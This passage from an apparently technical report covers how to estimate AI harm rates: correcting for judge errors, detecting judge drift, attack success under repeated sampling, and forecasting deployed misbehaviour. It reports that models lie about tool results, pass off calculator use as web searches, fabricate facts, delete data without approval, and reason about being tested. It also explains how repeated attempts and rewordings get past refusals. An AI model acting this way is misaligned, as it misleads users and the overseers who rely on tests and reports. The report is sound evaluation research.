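If the calibration set is a random sample from deployment, both corrections are right on average in large samples, so the better one is the one with lower variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference then has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach with yes/no labels.

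Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen between answers from Claude Opus 4 and one of three rival models. Each comparison had 400 to 500 votes, and the methods could use a random 10% of them as human labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the basic version and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Intervals as wide as Rogan–Gladen's are nearly useless, but the judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the method's intervals are widest when J is small because it divides by J. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the underlying rate to future work.

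When harm is rare, the judge may not help. If people label 1,000 random deployment responses in the running example, the human labels alone give a standard error of 0.045 percentage points. Basic prediction-powered inference raises it to 0.22 points and Rogan–Gladen to 0.25, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its labels remove. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.03, which gives the judge almost no weight and results in a standard error of 0.044 points. All four standard errors are more than twice the true harm rate of 0.02%.

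Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a Rogan–Gladen estimate is less noisy than an estimate from the same number of human labels. This judge would meet it only if the harm rate were above about 0.7%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Correcting win rates for judge errors can make a ranking of models worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected win rates put six models in exactly the right order in 86% of trials, while the corrected ones did so in 46%. With Gemini 3 Flash, a less accurate judge, correction raised that share from 0% to 37%.

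### How well the evaluator must know the specificity

When harm is rare, a small error in the judge's assumed specificity greatly changes the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.02% and the true specificity is 99.5%. An evaluator who assumes a specificity of 99.6% will estimate a harm rate of 0.13%, and one who assumes 99.4% will get −0.09%, which most evaluators would report as zero. In both cases, an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity moves the estimate by about 0.11 points, over five times the true rate. An error in sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 0.020% to 0.023%.

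Measuring specificity this precisely takes many labels. With 10,000 human-labelled harmless responses, the standard error of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is about 0.08 percentage points, four times the true rate. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 620,000 labels. If people could label random deployment responses instead, about 20,000 labels would give the same precision without a judge.

If people can read some of the deployment responses, a cheaper approach is to have them label a random sample of the flagged ones. This replaces the assumption about specificity with a direct measurement. Among 1,000 flagged responses, they would find about 35 harmful ones. Multiplying the flagged rate of 0.52% by 3.5% gives 0.018%, the rate of harm that the judge catches. Dividing that by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimated harm rate of 0.02%, with a standard error of only about 0.003 percentage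 points. The estimate still relies on the sensitivity measured in the test, so it will be too low if the judge misses a larger share of harm in deployment. Labelling some unflagged responses as well, as in the oversampling designs described earlier, would remove the assumption about sensitivity but add noise.

### When the error rates change too

A change in the mix of prompts can alter a judge's specificity even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless responses to harmful-intent prompts, perhaps because refusals often mention the danger, but only 0.1% of harmless responses to ordinary prompts. In the test, where the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the specificity is about 99.5%. In deployment, where nearly all prompts are ordinary, it is about 99.9%. The judge then flags 0.12% of deployment responses, and a Rogan–Gladen correction using the test's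 specificity gives an estimated harm rate of about −0.4%, which the evaluator would report as zero.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could affect the judge in this way, and suggest correcting each group separately before combining the results. In this example, correcting the two kinds of prompt separately and weighting the results by their shares of traffic would again give 0.02%. As with reweighting, the evaluator has to know which groups matter and have enough labels in each.

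New kinds of output can also make a judge less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts, and found that their accuracy on a balanced sample was little better than chance. Earlier validation studies had found high agreement with people. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, which leaves out the many obvious refusals. Still, the result shows that error rates measured on an ordinary validation set may not apply to new kinds of output.

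Fiedler gives an example in which sharing error rates between two models reversed a comparison. The judge, Mistral Large, decided whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer on biology questions. It recognised 99% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Rogan–Gladen, using error rates measured on Qwen's answers for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true value but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval just missed the true value.

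Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. But a small difference in J does not guarantee that the comparison is right. In mathematics, the difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

### Has the system changed, or the judge?

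A judge's error rates can also change, for example when a provider updates the model or someone edits its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with 12 versions of its prompt, and the measured harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of the variation came from rewording the same instructions. If a developer's measured harm rate suddenly doubles, the cause may be a more dangerous product or a stricter judge.

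*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the responses by using an anchor set, a collection of responses with human labels that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the responses and labels stay fixed, only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the labels. One monitor tracks that gap, and another tracks the scores of new responses. Both accumulate evidence like the gambler's wealth in Khosravi and Huo's method, so a team can check them after every response without raising the overall chance of a false alarm.

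If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the system. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of responses after the main monitor does, the method attributes the change to the judge. It does the same when both the system and the judge have changed, because the main monitor's scores are then unreliable.

Li tested this on quality scores for assistant answers and summaries, using 200 anchors and scoring one after every five new responses. When a newer Gemini model silently replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one scored after every 20 responses, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The new judge was more lenient, so it could not have triggered the main monitor, which detects only falling scores. A harder test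 used a stricter scoring prompt. With a waiting period of 300 responses, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in every run on summaries. Repeating a standard significance test after each new observation, a common practice, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs on assistant answers in which nothing had changed.

Fixed anchors can't reveal that an unchanged judge does worse on new kinds of responses, because they include no such responses. Detecting this requires fresh human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people label about 300 new items a week. The sample favours recent additions to the catalogue, where the judge is most likely to be wrong, and includes both items the judge accepted and items it rejected.

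Neither check is precise enough to support a Rogan–Gladen estimate of very rare harm. Among 300 harmless responses, a judge with 99.5% specificity wrongly flags 1.5 on average, and one with 99.4% specificity wrongly flags 1.8. That difference is too small to detect in a weekly sample, but it would move the estimated harm rate by more than five times the true rate.

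## What can an average say when attackers choose the prompts?

Reweighting and judge correction help estimate how often harm occurs across a given mix of prompts. An attacker looks for prompts that work instead of sending a typical mix, and can try again after each refusal. An average over test prompts can describe the attacker's chances only if the evaluator specifies which prompts the attacker can use and how many attempts to allow.

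### Three rates with the same name

Let h(g, a) be the chance that one attempt with attack a achieves goal g, such as getting the model to write a fraudulent email. Published attack success rates (ASRs) estimate at least three different quantities. If attempts are independent, they are:

| Quantity | What the evaluator averages over goals |
|---|---|
| Success per attempt | h(g, a) |
| Success per goal after k attempts | 1 − (1 − h(g, a))ᵏ |
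| Success with the best attack found for each goal | the highest h(g, a) among the attacks tried |

Suppose one attack works 60% of the time on half of the goals and never on the others, and a second attack has the same success rates with the halves swapped. Each attack succeeds in 30% of attempts across all goals. An attacker who tries the same attack twice on each goal achieves 42% of the goals, but could achieve 60% with one attempt per goal by using the better attack for each.

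The third quantity is easy to overestimate. If an evaluator tries 100 attacks on 100 prompts each, and every attack has a true success rate of 5%, the highest measured rate will typically be about 11% by chance. Rerunning that attack and estimating its success rate from only the new responses removes this bias.

### What a threat model has to specify

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that a threat model defines. The threat model consists of a success criterion, a distribution of attacker goals, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and access to the model's settings. The evaluator also has to say how to combine several attempts at one goal, since ASRs that combine them differently aren't comparable.

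Two ASRs with the same definition can also mislead if the test goals don't match the intended ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had written to violate AI providers' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of the responses it counted as successes may have been answers to acceptable questions.

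As in Fiedler's example, a judge can also distort a comparison if its error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. If the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second, the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. Error rates can also differ between attacks, because some attacks produce garbled responses that judges mistake for harmful ones.

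### How repeated attempts change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues also studied repeated sampling, using the 100 harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct dataset. They gave the requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

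The extra randomness lowered the chance of harm on many requests and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the small chances add up over many attempts.

Two sets of prompts with the same average chance of producing harm can give very different results under repeated attempts. As an extreme example, suppose every prompt in the first set has a 0.1% chance of producing harm. After 1,000 independent attempts per prompt, an attacker will have succeeded on about 63% of prompts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In the second set, suppose 1% of prompts have a 10% chance and the rest have none. The average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts per prompt succeed on only about 1% of prompts.

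If the average chance of harm per attempt is A, the success rate after k attempts lies between A and 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ. It equals A when each prompt either always or never produces harm, and reaches the upper limit when all prompts have the same chance. With A = 0.1% and k = 1,000, the range is 0.1% to 63%. A test with one response per prompt can't show where in that range a model falls, however many prompts it includes.

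*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compares single responses with repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests that use no attack technique. The single responses used the most predictable setting, and the repeated ones used a temperature of 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
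| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the single-response test, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 differed by only two requests out of 313, but after 10,000 attempts they differed by 47 percentage points. The exact figures in the last column are reliable only if the judge raises extremely few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, these errors alone would make 63% of requests appear to produce harm after 10,000 attempts.

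Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, reports a similar contrast. On 90 prompts with three responses each, the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored nearly the same on safety, 0.989 and 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the two measures score some responses differently. The safety score gives half credit to a response that neither refuses nor causes clear harm, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. Such responses made up 14% of Gemma's total. Applying the safety score's rules to the larger sample gives 0.924 for GPT-OSS and 0.876 for Gemma, so the scoring explains part of the contrast. Repeating the same prompts makes an average more precise without changing its expected value, but both scores fell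 by more than chance would explain, so the two tests probably differed in some other way. The clearest result is that GPT-OSS gave harmful responses 1.3% of the time and Gemma 5.4%, but those are also averages and don't show how the risk was spread across prompts.

### Predicting success after more attempts

If an evaluator can make only 100 attempts per goal but an attacker could make 1,000, the evaluator has to extrapolate. Calculating the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts directly from each goal's observed success rate gives too low a result, because any goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts gets an estimated chance of zero.

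Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a smooth curve, the beta distribution, to the way success chances vary across goals. Under this model, the share of goals that an attacker has not achieved after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The fit determines α, which depends on how many goals have chances close to zero. With n attempts already made, the prediction is

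success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

For example, if an attacker achieves 60% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts would halve the share of goals not achieved, from 40% to 20%, and the predicted success rate is 80%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

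The formula approaches 100% as N grows, so it can't represent goals that a model never helps with. Feng and colleagues also stress that α describes one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and may change if the requests do.

### Why a small shift ball doesn't describe an attacker

Suppose an attacker sends only prompts from a set that has probability m in the test, in the same proportions as in the test. Each of these prompts becomes 1/m times as common, and all others disappear. The distances from the test distribution are then

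TV = 1 − m

KL(Q||P) = ln(1/m)

If the set makes up 1% of the test, the TV distance is 0.99 and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. With a test harm rate of 0.5%, a TV ball of that radius allows harm rates up to 99.5%, and the corresponding KL ball allows up to about 92%. Capping how much more common any prompt can become gives a tighter upper bound of 50%, which the attacker reaches if all the harm in the test came from this 1% of prompts.

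If the attacker sends only prompts that are missing from the test, the KL divergence is infinite and the TV distance is 1, so neither gives a useful limit.

A small TV radius can be correct for the traffic as a whole without limiting how often an attack succeeds. Suppose 0.1% of deployment prompts use an attack that the test lacked, and the rest follow the test distribution. The TV distance is then 0.001, so the overall harm rate can be at most 0.1 percentage points above the test rate. But the attack could succeed every time, producing 1,000 harmful responses per million prompts.

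Attackers also choose their prompts in response to the model, so two models rarely face the same distribution of prompts. A test that gives both models the same prompts may rank them correctly on those prompts but wrongly against attackers who look for each model's weaknesses. Even a harmless-looking rewording can expose such a weakness. *Estimating Tail Risks* used a language model to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful response from about one in 8 million to 28%. An attacker who tried all 25 would find that rewording, which a user picking one at random would seldom use.

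Searching for failures in this way shows that they exist, but not how common they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first fix a distribution of prompts, so that their search can also estimate a probability. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 10% with the most extreme responses. They then generate variations on these prompts, accepting only those whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat the process until enough responses pass a chosen threshold. The estimated probability is the product of a factor of 0.1 for each round and the final share of responses past the threshold.

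Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models give runaway responses, rather than harmful ones. With their method, 3,700 evaluations were enough to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to about 0.03% of prompts. But the prompts were artificial strings generated using a small language model's vocabulary, and changing that small model could change the result greatly. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of a runaway response was 54.5% under one prompt distribution and 0.93% under another. The researchers therefore warn against treating such figures as deployment rates.

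### Forecasting the worst prompts from a smaller test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test to estimate how dangerous the worst prompts will be in a much larger deployment. The method relies on differences in risk between prompts that have produced no harmful responses so far. For example, one prompt may have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful response, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

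The evaluator first estimates h(x), the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, for each test prompt x. This can involve sampling many responses or calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. The next step is to convert each chance to a score:

ψ = −log(−log h(x))

The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with the share of test prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, that share is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 2/1,000 for the second highest. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that the logarithm of this share often falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

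log(share) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Fitting the line to the ten points gives a and b. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one deployment prompt in n should exceed:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

Converting this score back, with h = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)), gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

In practice, the straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log h by the same factor. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a chance of harm above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a chance above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast keeps halving it:

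| One prompt in | Has a chance of harm above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

In this example, a test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would almost certainly find no harm, but the forecast is that a deployment of a million prompts will probably include a prompt that produces harm about a third of the time.

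Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

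These tests measured the chance of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest chance of the term appearing would exceed 50%.

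The simulated deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in deployment would mean extending the line over six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked its accuracy over that range. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model, so their forecast accounts only for an increase in the number of prompts.

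*Estimating Tail Risks* reports that a related method, given 30% of the paper's 7,725 reworded requests, accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of nearly every request appeared in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can handle new requests.

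### When the tail forecast fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' forecast on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic. They measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of 2,050 others. They divided the prompts at random, so a shift between test and deployment can't explain the error.

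One possible cause is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. If such prompts are much riskier than the rest, the ten highest test scores contain no information about them, and the line describes only the common kinds. The method can also fail when the relationship between scores and shares is curved.

A small shift in the prompt distribution can make the forecast far worse. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the worst cases under two distributions can differ by any amount in a large enough deployment, however small the KL divergence and Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions. Suppose a kind of prompt that always produces harm has a probability of one in a trillion in the test distribution and one in a million in deployment. The KL divergence is only about 0.00001 nats, and the average harm rate rises by 0.0001 percentage points. But a billion test prompts would probably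 include none of this kind, while a billion deployment prompts would include about 1,000. So a bound on the shift can tightly limit the change in the average and still leave the worst case almost unrestricted.

Schwarzer and Niekum also measured the effect of a shift in attacks, using a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. When they based the forecast only on the mildest family of attacks and tested it on the other families, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They then trained the model so that its highest risk scores followed the forecast more closely, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59. That training requires examples from the deployment distribution, which evaluators don't have for attacks nobody has tried yet.

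## How well have test results predicted real deployments?

Checking a forecast of a deployed rate requires recording the forecast before seeing the outcome, then measuring the same behaviour in real traffic. OpenAI has done this for its GPT-5 series. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with outcomes after release.

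### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation uses a random sample of recent traffic instead of purpose-built test prompts. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from conversations with an existing model and keep each conversation up to that message. The new model then writes the next reply. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels each reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies flagged, with a tiny adjustment so that it is never exactly zero. After release, the same judge labels the new model's real replies.

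The researchers simulate only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, chats with attached files, and traffic from the API and the coding tool Codex. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary text chats better than they describe OpenAI's traffic as a whole.

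For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and 9 kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

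Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new model. The second uses Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The researchers converted its scores into forecast rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. This test covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

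### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Any method that predicts higher rates for the common behaviours will get a high correlation. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

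The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

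The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as the simulation predicted. The old rate was also too low, but only by a factor of three.

#### Compared with the previous model's rate

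The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers' test of whether the simulation was better gave p = 0.66, so the study shows no overall gain over assuming that the rates stay the same.

That figure comes from an analysis that the researchers corrected after seeing the outcomes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and the error made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. Before the correction, the test gave p = 0.20, which isn't convincing evidence either.

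A few common behaviours dominate this result. The score is based on how probable the observed counts were under the forecast. Its gap from a perfect score is kl(q||p), the coin-flip divergence from earlier sections, where q is the real rate and p is the forecast. The 21-fold error for calculator hacking adds about 0.0007 to the gap, while the 2.5-fold error for fabricated facts adds 0.0010 because that behaviour is nine times as common. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but it would have done much worse if lying about tools, its best result, were excluded instead.

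The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is always off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group.

#### Compared with deliberately hard prompts

Williams and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. Over the three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54%).

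Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had produced any on those prompts, so each time the test predicted no change, rather than a change in the wrong direction. Missing changes this way is a real weakness of a small, hard test. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, both close to chance.

The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's actual rates in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

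Before release, a developer has only the simulation's forecasts to judge which rates will change a lot. For eight behaviours, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those rates moved in the forecast direction. The other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, became more common although the forecasts implied a fall.

### Were the prompts or the environment to blame?

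A forecast can fail because users send the new model different prompts, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on both GPT-5.2's old conversations and GPT-5.4's own. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits exactly:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old prompts / simulated rate on new prompts) × (simulated rate on new prompts / real rate)

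The first ratio measures the effect of the change in prompts, and the second measures the effect of the environment. They correspond to the changed mix and the changed behaviour in the error formula at the start of this report, except that the ratios multiply instead of adding.

Differences between the simulated and real environments caused the largest forecast errors. If only the prompts had changed, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

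The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tool use is a more lasting problem, because a web search or file lookup may return a different result when the simulation repeats it.

#### What this means for theories of prompt shift

Importance weights, category averages and bounds over nearby prompt distributions all assume that only the mix of prompts changes. In this study, the largest errors arose because that assumption failed. Perfect weights would have corrected only the first ratio, and the forecast for calculator hacking would still have been at least eight times too low.

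A worst-case bound might have seemed to work. With a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 (0.0017%) and a KL radius of 0.05 nats, the upper limit is about 0.9%, more than 500 times the forecast. The real rate of 0.035% is well below this limit only because the limit is so loose.

The result doesn't show that prompt shift is generally small, because Williams and colleagues had already removed most of the difference between test and deployment prompts by sampling real traffic. Their old prompts, collected between December 2025 and January 2026, came from the same product as the new ones from March 2026. A purpose-built test can differ from traffic far more. In the running example, the mix of prompts alone caused a fifty-fold error.

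The figure of 2.5 also comes from the simulated environment. If new prompts triggered a behaviour only in the real product, for instance because the simulation handled a tool badly, the split would attribute the error to the environment. A better simulation might then show that the prompts have a larger effect.

Recent traffic seems safer for forecasting. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later found that a single model's rates often varied more from week to week than between consecutive releases. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the system prompt rather than from users.

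### Later forecasts

The GPT-5.4 study has been only partly followed up. Before that model's release, OpenAI published a forecast that 99.9534% of its replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The study later measured 63. The improved simulation had forecast 36.5, so the published forecast was closer for this behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the simulation experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. When the company released GPT-5.6, it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer that keeps improving its method also has to rerun the old version to learn how accurate its published forecasts were.

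OpenAI could still check the environment by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content, and most errors were small enough to be noise. For misaligned behaviour, the median was 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be noise. These figures leave out the effect of new prompts, so they don't show how accurate a forecast made before release would be.

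For GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in that release, the company compared the new model's simulated rate with GPT-5.5's. If the simulation halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. The comparison removes errors that affect both models equally, but it wouldn't have helped if GPT-5.4's calculator hacking depended on the real environment and GPT-5.2's didn't.

#### Coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate because they may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. They tested this approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

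This tool simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

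If a judge finds no difference, there may still be one, as with the classifiers that estimate total variation. In later tests with newer models, the simulated session won only about 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for GPT-6 Astra.

There is some direct evidence that these simulations can predict a change. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

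In a separate account of a long-running agent, OpenAI says that improving the agent's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. This suggests that deliberately hard tests can guide improvements even when their scores are poor estimates of deployed rates.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Replayed conversations look much more like real use than standard evaluations do. In the GPT-5.2 experiment from the start of this report, the model labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each standard evaluation. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled often involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

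Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning to see whether the model thinks about tests without being asked. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% in a set of tests for scheming and 76% in a set of tests for cheating on tasks. A monitor model judged that this reasoning influenced decisions far more in those tests than in real conversations.

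This makes test recognition a plausible source of error in standard safety tests, but it doesn't show how large the error is, because the monitor judged the influence of test recognition by reading the model's reasoning. Measuring the effect would require changing only the model's belief that it was in a test and comparing its harm rates.

Newer models may also find more clues that they are being tested in simulated agent sessions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models, so the higher rates in simulation might reflect the models, the simulation or both. By contrast, rates of metagaming were almost identical in real and simulated traffic.

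In this simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol received 73. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned being in a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Forecasts from public conversations

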